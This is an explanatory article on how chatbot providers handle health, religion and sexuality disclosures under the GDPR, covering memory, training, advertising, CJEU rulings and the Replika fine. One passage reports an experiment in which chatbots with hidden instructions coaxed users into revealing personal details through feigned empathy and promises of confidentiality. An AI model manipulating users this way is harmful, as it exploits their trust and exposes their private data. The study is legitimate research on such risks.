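# Sensitive personal data in AI chatbot conversations: legal categories, model training and advertising

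## What do people tell chatbots, and where does a message go?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer questions that people type in ordinary language. A useful answer often depends on who is asking, so people mention personal details such as an illness, a religious fast, a debt or a quarrel with a partner. Much of this is sensitive data, a general term for information about matters such as health, faith, sexuality and politics. Many countries protect it more strictly than other personal information.

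The main law in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It covers nearly everything a company might do with personal data (any information about an identifiable person), from collecting and storing to analysing and sharing. A company needs a legal basis for each purpose, such as the person's consent or the need to perform a contract with that person. It may not collect data for one stated purpose and then reuse them for an incompatible one, a rule called purpose limitation. Unless an exception applies, Article 9(1) prohibits processing special category data, which include data revealing religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation.

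Most of these duties fall on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. For a consumer chatbot, that is usually the company behind it. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (August 2026 version) lists OpenAI Ireland Limited, in Dublin, as the controller for ChatGPT users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and a company in San Francisco as the controller for everyone else.

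### An example message

Suppose a man types this into a free ChatGPT account: "I'm a man with newly diagnosed diabetes. My husband and I are fasting for Ramadan. What should we eat before dawn?"

He states his sex, that he has diabetes, roughly when he was diagnosed, and that he and his husband are fasting. He doesn't say that he is gay or bisexual, or that he is Muslim, but most readers would infer the first immediately and the second with some confidence, though people do sometimes join a partner's fast. His question is about breakfast. He had to mention the diabetes and the fast to get safe advice, but he mentioned his husband only incidentally.

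The message also indicates that the writer's husband is in a same-sex marriage and observing a religious fast, though he did not write it or agree to anything. The message contains no names, but OpenAI holds the writer's name and contact details with the account, and anyone who knows the writer can work out who the husband is. Whether each of these facts, stated or implied, is special category data is a separate legal question.

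### The path through a consumer service

The message leaves the man's phone together with his IP address, the time and details of the device. OpenAI processes it on servers that may be in the United States. The model generates an answer using the text, any standing instructions the man has written and details remembered from earlier chats. If the system searches the web first, it may send some of the message to search partners. *Memory in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, explains that remembered details such as dietary preferences can shape a search query, and search partners handle what they receive under their own terms.

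OpenAI then keeps the conversation in the man's history until he deletes it. It removes the data within 30 days of deletion, unless it has to keep the data for security or legal reasons, or has already stripped the text of identifiers and separated it from his account to improve its models.

Some of the content may also be saved in memory, the feature that carries details from one chat into later ones. The older version of ChatGPT's memory keeps a list of short entries, and the newer one continually updates a summary. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete an entry that came from it, so a line such as "User has diabetes and fasts for Ramadan" could outlast the conversation. OpenAI says on a help page for its "Your Year with ChatGPT" feature that it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. But on its general memory page, it warns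 that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested their own data under the GDPR and donated it. The histories held 2,050 memory entries. For 96% of them, the researchers found no request to remember anything in the message that triggered the entry. GPT-4o labelled 7% of entries as containing special category data, most often about health, and 54% of participants had at least one such entry. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100, so the 7% is rough.

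Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found nearly the same share of unrequested entries, 95%, among 7,051 entries from 766 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Both teams identified requests by searching for phrases like "remember this", which misses requests worded differently, but the share of unrequested entries is far too high for that to explain. Zaman and Hoque also report health information in 41% of entries. This figure is less reliable, because the model that classified the entries also rated 82% of them as posing no health privacy risk, and most of the "health" entries recorded things like age or occupation. Both studies concern the older, list-based memory.

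Meanwhile, automated systems check the message for abuse. In *Transparency & content moderation*, OpenAI lists classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists among its tools, and staff may read what these tools flag. People may also read chats for other reasons. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reproduces a clause from Google's Gemini notice under which human reviewers, some of them working for outside contractors, read a subset of chats to improve Google's services. Under the March 2025 version of the notice, Google kept reviewed chats for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even if the user deleted the account's Gemini activity.

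Next, OpenAI may use the man's chats and remembered details to train later models if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. He can switch it off. According to the clause that ConductAtlas reproduces, Anthropic also trains on consumer chats unless the user opts out, and even then it uses chats flagged for safety review and chats that users report themselves.

Because the man has a free account, he may also see ads. If he has consented to personalised ads, OpenAI can choose them using the current chat, his past chats, his reactions to earlier ads and information from advertisers. If he has chosen generic ads, OpenAI still uses the current chat, along with his location, the time of day and the type of device. A question about meals before dawn could bring up an ad for groceries or a glucose monitor on either setting, unless a company rule on sensitive topics prevents it. OpenAI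 gives advertisers aggregate reports of views and clicks.

Finally, the page or app may run code from other companies, for example to count visits, and that code can send data about the visit separately from the chatbot. OpenAI lists web analytics services among its vendors.

### Three purposes

These steps serve three purposes. Service operation means using a message to answer the user and to run and secure the service. Model training means using stored conversations to adjust a model's parameters, so that later versions behave differently. Advertising means using the message, or what the company knows about its author, to choose and measure ads. The same sentence about diabetes can serve all three, and OpenAI gives a different legal basis for different uses:

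| Use | Information involved | Legal basis OpenAI gives |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | The message and other content, account and device data | Contract with the user |
| Preventing abuse | The same, plus data from security partners | Legal obligation or legitimate interests |
| Training models | Content, if the training setting is on | Legitimate interests |
| Personalised ads | Current and past chats, ad history, advertisers' data | Consent |
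| Generic ads | Current chat, location, time of day, device type | Legitimate interests |

A company that relies on legitimate interest does not need consent, but it must show that the processing is necessary for a real interest of its own or of someone else, and that the user's interests do not outweigh that interest. Every entry in the last column is an ordinary legal basis, which any processing of personal data requires. Processing special category data also requires an Article 9 exception.

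Memory fits in more than one row. It is part of running the service because it exists to improve answers, but OpenAI may also train models on its contents.

When an employer, school or hospital buys ChatGPT for its people, OpenAI processes their chats on the customer's behalf, and the customer usually becomes the controller. OpenAI does not train on content from these business accounts by default, but their administrators may be able to read what members type. If the man asked his question through his employer's account, OpenAI would have less freedom to reuse it, but his employer might learn about his illness, his fast and his marriage.

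### How much people disclose

In an early study, *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues sampled 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million chats whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their data. A commercial detection tool found personal identifiers in over 70% of the sampled conversations. GPT-4 then labelled the conversations by topic, and almost 15% touched on a sensitive matter, such as drug use or sexual preferences, that such tools are not built to catch. Health care came up in 4.1% and politics or religion in 0.7%.

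The 70% figure is easy to overinterpret. Most of the items the tool flagged were names of people and organisations, many of them in stories that users had asked the model to write. The tool also sometimes mistook program code for web addresses. A message on a sensitive topic does not necessarily reveal anything about the user; one of the health examples is a question about the minimum age for taking steroids in Estonia. The researchers also suspected that WildChat attracted people with more sensitive or forbidden tasks than usual.

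Newer studies use complete chat histories, which people export from their own accounts and donate. The largest, *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026), used an open model, Llama 3.3, to classify 1.24 million messages from paid crowd workers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The model flagged 34.5% of them as containing personal information. Most of that information was mundane, and jobs and education alone made up a quarter of it. Physical health accounted for 3.9% of the flagged messages, religion for 3.0%, political views for 1.5%, mental health for 1.4% and sexual orientation for 0.1%. Together, these five categories make up about 3.4% of all messages.

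The median donor in the main part of this pool had written 427 messages. At the average rate of about one in thirty, roughly fifteen of those would be on these subjects. The count is probably too low for the rarer categories. The shares in the table add up to 100%, which implies one label per message, so the Ramadan message would most likely count as health, and what it reveals about religion and sexual orientation would go unrecorded. Disclosures were split almost evenly between the two halves of a donor's history, with an average of 52% of flagged messages in the first half.

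Zaman and Hoque drew on the same pool of donors and found personal health information in 21% of 179,057 conversations, a much higher figure. I guess from the definitions alone that two things explain most of the difference.

A conversation contains about six user messages on average, so it has more chances to include a disclosure than a single message does. The category is also wide. It includes diet, exercise and sleep habits, as well as an age or occupation given as background to a health question. The two highest risk levels, which cover details such as a stigmatised condition or the name of a clinic, accounted for 3.6% of conversations. None of the donors in either study lived in Europe, and crowd workers may use chatbots differently from other people, so the exact rates may not apply to other users.

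How much people reveal also depends on the chatbot. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots with different hidden instructions. Chatbots instructed to seek personal details obtained significantly more of them than ordinary chatbots did. The most effective approach was a reciprocal one, in which the chatbot offered empathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality. Participants saw it as hardly riskier than the ordinary chatbot. These chatbots were deliberately manipulative, but warmth is normal in commercial chatbots too. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 US users who had asked chatbots about sexual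 and reproductive health. The chatbots' human-like manner was one of the attractions, along with their usefulness and easy access. Many users had shared intimate details, though most were more guarded about abortion.

### What a model can infer

Counts of disclosures leave out what a reader can infer about a person. Measuring this requires knowing the truth about the person, which real chat logs rarely contain. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, October 2026) therefore used synthetic users. Their 240 profiles came from a US national health survey, 80 at each of three levels of psychological distress. Each profile recorded 21 attributes, including age, occupation, sexual orientation and history of counselling. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the person, with instructions to treat personal information as private by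 default, and GPT-5.4 played the chatbot without seeing the profile. In a separate step, GPT-5.4 was given each finished transcript and made up to three ranked guesses for each attribute.

Its first guesses recovered 33% of the average profile, about seven attributes out of 21. Counting all three guesses, it recovered 41%. When it did guess, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. In 239 of the 240 conversations it correctly identified at least one of six sensitive mental health attributes, and in 45% it identified all six. In the worst case it reconstructed 15 attributes of a 43-year-old married health practitioner with anxiety and depression, including her level of education. People in greater distress were no more exposed than others.

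The mental health figures are the least surprising, since every conversation was about mental health and the simulated users knew their own distress scores. Comparison with real counselling transcripts also suggests that this setup affected the figures. The model found evidence on about nine attributes per conversation in both sets, but the simulated users revealed their level of depression about three times as often as real clients, and their age and sex much less often. The model also found evidence of sexual orientation in fewer synthetic conversations (18%) than real ones (32%). Its first guess was right in 40 of the 43 synthetic cases, but "straight" would be right for most people, so this result is weak evidence of how well the model would identify a gay user. Religion was not among the 21 attributes.

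Zaman and Garimella used Llama 3.3 to infer donors' characteristics from donated chat histories, after removing all messages that their filter flagged as explicit statements about age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The model's weighted F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. For 212 Indian donors, it was 0.71 for religion and 0.52 for voting preference.

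The result for religion is weaker than it looks. If about 80% of those donors were Hindu, as in India's population, a program that always answered "Hindu" would also score about 0.71. The gender and country results are well above such baselines, but the model made systematic mistakes. It misidentified half of the women as men, often because they had asked technical questions, and it placed many Nigerians and Pakistanis in the United States or Britain.

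The man with diabetes is a much easier case than either experiment. He revealed in one sentence that he has a male spouse and observes Ramadan, so a model doesn't need months of history to infer these facts.

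## When does something said in a chat count as sensitive data under the GDPR?

Article 9(1) of the GDPR contains a closed list. Unless an exception applies, it prohibits the processing of personal data that reveal a person's:

- racial or ethnic origin
- political opinions
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- trade union membership

It also prohibits processing genetic data, biometric data (such as a face scan) used to uniquely identify someone, health data, and data about a person's sex life or sexual orientation.

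The GDPR defines health data as data related to someone's physical or mental health that reveal information about their health status. Under its preamble, this includes information about disability, disease risk, medical history and treatment, whatever the source. A diagnosis that a patient types into a chatbot is therefore health data, just like one in a hospital file.

Article 9's list leaves out much of what people would hesitate to tell a stranger. A €40,000 credit card debt is ordinary personal data, and so are grief, immigration status, a failing marriage, age and location. Criminal convictions are not on the list either, though Article 10 has separate rules for them. The company still needs a legal basis to process any of this data and must respect purpose limitation, but it does not need an Article 9 exception.

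*Rethinking Sensitive Data in the Age of AI* (2025), a paper from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), traces the idea of sensitive data to European privacy laws of the 1970s, which were written by people who knew from the continent's recent history how certain information could be misused. That may be why the GDPR's list of sensitive data reflects the grounds on which states and employers have persecuted or excluded people, and leaves out bank balances. CIPL is a think tank within the law firm Hunton, funded partly by the firm and more than 85 member companies.

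People writing about a subject that isn't on the GDPR's list of sensitive data often disclose something that is. Someone who writes "I haven't slept since Mum died, and the doctor has put me on antidepressants" is disclosing health data as well as grief. An asylum seeker who explains why she fled will probably reveal her religion, ethnic origin or political opinions.

### How the Court extended the list to implied facts

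The list does not specify whether a person has to state a fact outright. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has answered that question in a series of cases referred by national courts. In such cases, the CJEU interprets EU law and the national court decides the dispute. The CJEU's interpretation also binds other courts that face the same issue.

The leading case is the CJEU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), which lawyers call *OT* after the applicant. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the official's spouse, cohabitee or partner. OT had not filed a declaration and challenged the commission's decision in court. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but the Lithuanian court thought readers could deduce an official's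 sexual orientation from it.

The wording of Article 9(1) made this question difficult because the article refers to data "revealing" religion or political opinions, but to data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. "Revealing" fits facts a reader has to infer, while "concerning" seems to require a more direct link. On a literal reading, a clue to someone's religion would count as sensitive data, but a clue to their sexual orientation might not.

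The CJEU rejected that distinction. It noted that the GDPR's own definition of health data uses the word "reveal". It also reasoned that the list is meant to give people stronger protection against particularly serious intrusions into private life, and that excluding indirect disclosures would make that protection ineffective. Publishing data that could indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation therefore counts as processing special category data.

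A year later, in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (CJEU, 2023), the Court applied the same approach to online tracking. Facebook used cookies and embedded code to collect data about its users' visits to other websites and apps, then linked the data to their accounts and used it. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, objected. The German court asked whether this counted as processing special category data when the sites related to a listed subject.

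The CJEU held that the data were sensitive if they allowed information in one of the listed categories to be revealed, whether about the user or anyone else. It did not matter whether the information was correct or whether Facebook was trying to obtain it. In some cases, visiting a website or app could be enough, even if the user typed nothing. But the CJEU left it to the German court to check whether the data "actually allow such information to be revealed".

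Under the same judgment, if a company collects data items together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition, unless an exception applies.

*Lindenapotheke* (CJEU, 2024) concerned a German pharmacist who sold medicines on Amazon. A competitor sued for unfair competition, and the German appeal court agreed that the pharmacist was processing health data without the customers' explicit consent. Only pharmacies may sell these medicines, but buyers need no prescription, so a customer might well be ordering for somebody else. The law firm Bird & Bird notes in *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision* that the Advocate General, who advises the CJEU before it rules, did not think such orders contained health data.

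The CJEU disagreed with its adviser. An order links a medicine, and so the conditions it treats, to a person with a name and an address. The order details count as health data if someone could deduce information about that person's health from them, even if the customer is only probably the patient. If the medicine is for someone else, that person may be identifiable too, for example because the parcel goes to their home or the customer mentions a family member in a message about the order.

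The category has limits. In July 2026 the CJEU ruled in a case about four athletes sanctioned for doping in Austria, whose names, offences and penalties were due to be published online. The athletes argued that the notices contained health data. According to the CJEU's press release on the case (2026), such notices in principle do not, unless they give the name or category of the banned substance or method and this could reveal something about the athlete's health when combined with other information. Insulin would be a plausible example, because it is banned in sport as a performance enhancer, but athletes with diabetes can apply for a medical exemption.

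### The example message

None of these cases involved a chatbot, but their reasoning easily applies to the question from the man who asked what he and his husband should eat before dawn, which suggests both his sexual orientation and his religion.

| Words in the message | What they reveal | About whom | Special category data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm a man" | Sex | The writer | Not alone |
| "newly diagnosed diabetes" | Illness | The writer | Yes, stated directly |
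| "I'm a man" with "My husband" | Sexual orientation | Both men | Yes, by deduction |
| "fasting for Ramadan" | Religious belief | Both men | Very probably, by deduction |
| "What should we eat before dawn?" | Mealtimes | Both men | Not alone |

The diabetes is clearly health data. The marriage is similar to the one in *OT* and, if anything, a clearer case, because nobody has to infer anyone's sex from a first name. A reader can't tell whether each man is gay or bisexual, but either would be information about his sexual orientation.

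The fast is less direct evidence of religion, since people sometimes fast to keep a partner company. But Islam exempts the sick from fasting, so a man who fasts despite a new diagnosis of diabetes probably takes the obligation seriously. *Lindenapotheke* suggests that a probable inference is enough for data to count as sensitive. That case was about health, but the Court had already refused in *OT* to apply different standards to different categories of sensitive data.

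The marriage and the fast are also facts about the husband. The GDPR protects him only if he can be identified, directly or indirectly, and the name on the writer's account is usually enough to identify him.

The company receives the message as one piece of text and cannot separate the sentences before they arrive. Under the mixed-data rule in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the prohibition therefore most likely extends to the whole message, including the question about breakfast, which reveals nothing on the list by itself.

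It is less clear how far that rule reaches beyond a single message. Chats arrive one message at a time, so a company could argue that it can separate a question about diabetes from one about spreadsheets. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, seemed to take a stricter view in draft guidelines of October 2024. *The legal bases for processing of non-sensitive and sensitive data* (Korff, 2024) quotes the passage, which treats a data set with at least one sensitive item as sensitive "in its entirety". The passage mentions en bloc collection as a particular instance, not as a condition.

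Under the EDPB's version, the prohibition would cover almost all stored chat data. About 3.4% of messages in Zaman and Garimella's chat logs disclosed sensitive information. At that rate, a random sample of 100 messages would have about a 97% chance of including at least one sensitive item, and a training set of a million messages would include about 34,000.

### Harder messages

Suppose a woman writes, "My friend Anna has bipolar disorder. How can I support her?" The health information is about Anna, not the user, but under both *Meta* and *Lindenapotheke* that makes no difference, provided Anna is identifiable. Her first name may be enough to identify her if the company also knows who the writer is and earlier chats mention where Anna works. If an exception depends on explicit consent, Anna has to be the one who gives it.

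The 
message "A friend of mine has bipolar disorder", with no other details, probably does not identify the friend. But people who ask on behalf of a friend sometimes mean themselves. In *Lindenapotheke*, the pharmacist couldn't tell whether customers were buying medicines for themselves, and their orders still counted as health data. A chatbot company would be in a similar position if it argued that the user was writing about a friend. The inference that the information is about the user is somewhat weaker in the chatbot case, though, because the user has said it is about someone else and the pharmacist's customers had not.

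If a novelist asks a chatbot for a scene in which Daniel, a gay priest, learns that he has HIV, the details about Daniel are not personal data, because he does not exist. This exclusion matters in practice, because many of the names that Mireshghallah and colleagues' detection tool flagged in real chats came from stories. The details would be personal data if Daniel were a thinly disguised real person whom readers could recognise. The story may also contain personal data if it reveals something about its author. A single scene reveals very little, but a user who returns to Daniel every night for a year, and keeps asking how he should tell his parents, may be describing their own life.

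A request for a church's opening hours is the hardest of these messages to classify, because "When is St Mary's open on Sunday?" could come from a parishioner, a tourist or an electrician. The closest precedent is *Meta*, under which website visits may reveal a listed trait in some cases, but only if the trait can actually be inferred from them. One question about opening hours probably doesn't allow that inference, but a chat history that records weekly questions about Mass times, followed by one about how to prepare for confession, probably does.

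The user's religion becomes special category data somewhere between those two, but the Court has not said where. In *Lindenapotheke* it required only "a certain degree of probability", without giving a figure. A workable test would have to consider how much the message adds to what anyone would have guessed without it, not just whether a guess about the person is likely to be right. Otherwise, questions about spreadsheets from a user in India would absurdly count as religious data, because "Hindu" would be a good guess about most people there. The ruling on doping bans is at least compatible with such a test, since the name of a drug may reveal much more about an athlete's health than the ban alone.

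A company can also infer something false about a user. Suppose a Christian woman asks for pre-dawn recipes because she is keeping her Muslim flatmate company, and the chatbot saves "User is Muslim" to its memory. The entry is still special category data, because the GDPR's prohibition on processing such data applies whether or not the data is accurate. The rule makes sense, since an employer or border official who saw the entry could not tell that it was wrong and might act on it.

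The rule on accuracy could apply widely because language models guess so readily. If a company stored guesses about users' religion or voting with their accounts, like the guesses in Zaman and Garimella's study, it would need an Article 9 exception for the wrong guesses as well as the right ones.

### Should the category be this broad?

Supporters of the broad reading say that any data that could reveal a listed trait should count as sensitive, whatever the company intends to do with them. Under the EDPB's draft, as Korff quotes it, the test is whether it is "objectively possible to infer sensitive information from the data processed".

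The main argument for counting indirect disclosures is that a narrower rule would be easy to evade. If only explicit statements counted, a company could delete the word "Ramadan" from its records but keep a month of requests for pre-dawn meals. Anyone who checked the dates could still infer that the user was observing Ramadan. A similar argument supports disregarding the company's purpose in keeping a chat. The chat can remain stored after that purpose has ended, and a hacker who steals it could use it for a different one.

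Critics doubt that such a broad category has any useful boundary. According to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, a law firm's commentary, the *OT* ruling was "likely to have a significant impact" on organisations that process personal data. After *Lindenapotheke*, the academic commentary *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law* raised the question of what limits, if any, the notion of sensitive data still has.

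CIPL proposes that lawmakers regulate sensitive uses of data instead of sensitive categories. A company would assess the risk of each use based on the type of data, context, purpose, parties involved and available safeguards. Some data would be presumed "likely sensitive", but a company could rebut this with a proper risk assessment and suitable protections. CIPL's members would benefit from this change, but the idea also has academic support. CIPL cites the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who argued in 2024 for rules based on harm and risk.

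One of CIPL's examples is a self-driving car that films people outside a hospital, a place of worship or a political event. The images might reveal illness, faith or politics, but the car needs them to avoid hitting anyone, and its operator can't practically ask pedestrians for explicit consent. Answering the man's question about breakfast is comparable, since the company needs the sensitive details only to give him a safe answer. A use-based rule would probably place few restrictions on that answer but many on an advertising profile built from the same message.

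CIPL also argues that fixed categories can protect too little. Article 9(1) omits the rent and phone payment records that lenders use to judge loan applicants, which CIPL includes in its own table of sensitive data. CIPL also points out that the GDPR already defines one category partly by purpose, since biometric data are on the list only when processed to identify someone uniquely. Without that condition, every ordinary photograph of a face might count.

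The biometric example can support either side. It shows that a definition based on purpose is workable, but the drafters specified a purpose for biometric data and not for data on health, religion or sexual orientation. Similarly, the lack of special protection for financial data is a reason to regulate harmful uses of that data, but not obviously a reason to relax the rules on health data.

Supporters of the broad reading can also reply that special category status does not rule out using the data. The Court noted in *Lindenapotheke* that a pharmacy may still process health data if it meets one of the conditions in Article 9(2). A risk-based rule would let a company that wants to use the data make the first assessment of how dangerous that use is, and users would rarely see the assessment or be able to challenge it.

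CIPL responds that the exceptions are too narrow and that consent is often impractical, as it would be for the pedestrians or for Anna. It also warns that trying to find and remove every sensitive item can create new risks, because it requires more processing. This objection is strong for chatbots, because a company that wants to know which messages reveal a user's faith has to scan everyone's messages for signs of faith. It could avoid the search by treating every chat as sensitive, but the critics consider that excessive.

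The broad reading correctly describes current law. Three judgments of the CJEU's Grand Chamber, the 15-judge formation that hears its most important cases, support it, and the 2026 ruling on athletes keeps the test of whether data indirectly reveals sensitive information. CIPL's proposal to regulate uses instead of categories would require legislators to amend the GDPR. The European Commission proposed amendments to it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law.

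Few messages disclose anything on the GDPR's list of special categories, although counting implied facts would raise the share. But disclosures add up over hundreds of messages, so most regular users will have special category data somewhere in their history, even if they have hardly ever discussed anything they would call private. The critics' claim that almost every chat would count is therefore about right for whole accounts, though too strong for single messages. The share of messages that count is also likely to grow without any change in the law. If the test is what someone could objectively infer from a text, more text will meet it as models improve.

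## May a provider process a sensitive message just to answer it?

A company that wants to process special category data needs an entry from each of two lists in the GDPR: a legal basis from Article 6(1) and an exception from Article 9(2). There are six legal bases and ten exceptions, and they correspond only in part:

| Legal basis in Article 6(1) | Nearest exception in Article 9(2) |
|---|---|
| Consent | Explicit consent |
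| Contract with the person | None in general; a contract with a health professional, for care |
| Legal obligation | Duties under employment and social security law |
| Vital interests | Vital interests, if the person is unable to consent |
| Public task | Substantial public interest or public health, based on a law |
| Legitimate interest | None |

The remaining exceptions cover data that people have "manifestly made public", legal claims, archives, research, and the members of religious, political and similar non-profit bodies.

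OpenAI's legal basis for answering messages is its contract with the user, which is sound under Article 6. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU held that a company can rely on a contract only if the processing is "objectively indispensable" to what it has promised the user, and a chatbot can't answer a message without reading it. But Article 9(2) has no general exception for contracts, so OpenAI needs one of the exceptions it does list to process the details about the diabetes, the fast and the marriage, even just to suggest a breakfast.

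OpenAI cannot rely on the contract basis for the husband's data, because that basis applies only to a contract with the person whose data the company processes, and he is not a party to the writer's contract. It would need another basis, most plausibly legitimate interest.

### Does any exception fit?

A provider could most obviously rely on explicit consent. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explained what this requires in advice to a business that wanted to draft replies to clients with ChatGPT. (The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU.) The person must consent in a clear statement, not by some other affirmative action. The consent must also specify the nature of the special category data and be separate from any other consents the business seeks.

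The man's message contains a clear statement about diabetes, but he hasn't said that he agrees to anything, and nobody has told him which of his details are special category data or what will happen to them. Explicit consent cannot rest on an inference from his question that he wouldn't mind. A clause in the privacy policy isn't enough either, because according to the ICO, a business that merely updates its policy has not obtained even ordinary consent.

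He also has not "manifestly made public" his illness by typing it into an app. In *Meta*, the CJEU considered whether this exception covered information that people had typed into other websites and their clicks on "Like" and "Share" buttons. The Court held that people make such data public only if they have explicitly chosen beforehand to let an unlimited number of people see it, for example through a privacy setting they understood. The law firm Fieldfisher concludes in *The CJEU's judgement in Meta Platforms Inc v Bundekartellamt* that a company without such a setting must obtain explicit consent.

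A chat is normally visible only to the user, the company and its contractors, not to an unlimited audience. If the man posted a screenshot of it on an open forum, he would make his own diabetes public. The exception still wouldn't cover his husband's religion, because it applies only to what people disclose about themselves.

The health care exception allows processing that is necessary for diagnosis or treatment, under a law or a contract with a health professional. Someone bound by professional secrecy must handle the data or be responsible for it. A doctor could use this exception to record both the fast and the diabetes, since both affect the treatment. OpenAI is not the man's doctor, and it describes even its dedicated health feature as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". A hospital that ran a chatbot under its clinicians' supervision would have a much better case for relying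 on the exception.

The substantial public interest exception requires a basis in EU or national law, so a company can't invoke it just because its product is useful. Such a law might cover some of what a chatbot company does, such as acting on signs that a child is in danger, but is unlikely to cover meal planning. The vital interests exception is narrower because it applies only when someone is physically or legally unable to consent. An adult who can describe chest pain to a chatbot can usually also give or refuse consent.

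For an ordinary consumer chatbot, that leaves explicit consent.

### The user asked for it

A good practical objection is that the man mentioned his diabetes because he wanted the chatbot to take it into account. Asking him first whether the company may read his diagnosis adds a click and gives him very little extra protection. If the company ignores the diagnosis because it lacks consent, it may give him dangerous advice, since fasting can be risky for people with diabetes. The prohibition exists to prevent serious intrusions into private life, and using a fact for the purpose he supplied it hardly seems intrusive.

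This argument has only partial support in law. In the ICO's view, a business needs an Article 9 condition "whether the data is requested or provided without prompting". But the ICO accepts that a business can't always have one in place when somebody volunteers the information. The business should then handle the data sensitively and review as soon as possible whether it needs to keep the data. If so, it must identify a suitable condition. Otherwise, it should delete the data. The ICO adds that this may also apply to facts the business could infer.

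This is a sensible compromise, but chatbot companies can't rely on it heavily. The GDPR contains no such grace period, and the ICO labels its reply as guidance, not legal advice. The reply also concerned a business whose clients might mention an injury when they wrote in, whereas chatbot companies routinely receive health questions. OpenAI reported in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. A company that expects millions of such messages has time to prepare an exception for them.

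The provider could ask for consent once, on a screen shown before the first chat. It could state there that it will use whatever the user writes about health, religion, politics or sexuality to answer questions, and the user could tick a box to agree. People may not be consenting freely if they can't use the service otherwise, but this seems a minor difficulty when the provider uses a message only to answer it, because it can't answer a message it isn't allowed to read.

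No such screen can cover the husband, or Anna, the friend with bipolar disorder, because neither is there to be asked. None of the other exceptions plausibly fits them either. Read strictly, Article 9 therefore stops a chatbot company from helping someone support an identifiable friend who is ill. The legislators are very unlikely to have wanted this, and a court might well look for a way around it. But the legislators left contracts and legitimate interest off the second list, so a company can't rely on either, even if the result is inconvenient.

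### The Replika decision

Luka, a San Francisco company, has made the practical argument to a regulator. It runs Replika, a companion chatbot that users can set up as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy, citing possible breaches of several GDPR articles, including Article 9.

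Luka answered that it did not collect special category data. It also argued that users shared such data spontaneously and that their sharing "must therefore be qualified as covered by explicit consent". These claims conflict, since consent would only matter if Luka did process such data. The second claim restates the practical argument in legal terms, and its weakness is that the users had not agreed to any specified use.

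The Garante's formal charges of February 2024 no longer mentioned Article 9, and its final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025*, contains no finding on it. The Garante did find that on the day of its first order, Luka had not identified a legal basis for each of its uses of data. Luka's privacy policy referred only in general terms to providing the service, users' consent and whatever else data protection law might authorise. The policy was available only in English, gave no storage periods and could mislead users about transfers of their data to the United States. Luka also had no age checks, although it said that Replika was for adults only.

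The fine was €5 million, according to the authority's press release, *AI: Il Garante sanziona la società che gestisce il chatbot "Replika"* (2025). The Garante also ordered Luka to correct its privacy policy and age checks within 30 days. Both documents carry a note about a pending appeal. Luka had not responded to the formal charges. It had argued earlier that it had an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have put the Dutch authority in charge, but the Garante found no evidence of a Dutch establishment.

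In March 2026, a Rome court annulled the Garante's €15 million fine against OpenAI, almost entirely on procedural grounds, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026).

The Replika decision is limited authority on sensitive chats because the Garante did not decide whether Luka's legal bases were valid. By February 2024, Luka had amended its policy to list a legal basis for each use, and the Garante accepted that this corrected its earlier failure to name any. Luka relied on contract for chatting and on legitimate interest for developing its model, and the Garante left the validity of both to a separate investigation. A company can therefore be fined for failing to name its legal bases, but whether confiding in a chatbot ever amounts to explicit consent remains undecided.

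### How providers handle the gap

Privacy policies usually name a legal basis under Article 6 for each use of personal data, as OpenAI's and Luka's now do, but that alone doesn't establish whether Article 9 permits processing sensitive data.

Companies can also warn users not to disclose anything sensitive. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* tells users who report a missing health care provider to support not to include medical information. That works because the support desk needs to know only which provider is missing. In a chat, users who obeyed such a warning would get worse answers, and the company would still need an exception for everyone who ignored it. A warning is also hard to reconcile with a product that invites questions about lab results.

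The third approach is a separate area for sensitive subjects. In January 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, where users could connect medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI stored Health conversations and files apart from other chats, with extra encryption, and did not use the conversations to train its foundation models. Health also had its own memories. ChatGPT could bring in context from ordinary chats, such as a recent move, but could not use information from Health outside it. When someone began a health conversation elsewhere in ChatGPT, OpenAI planned to suggest moving it into Health.

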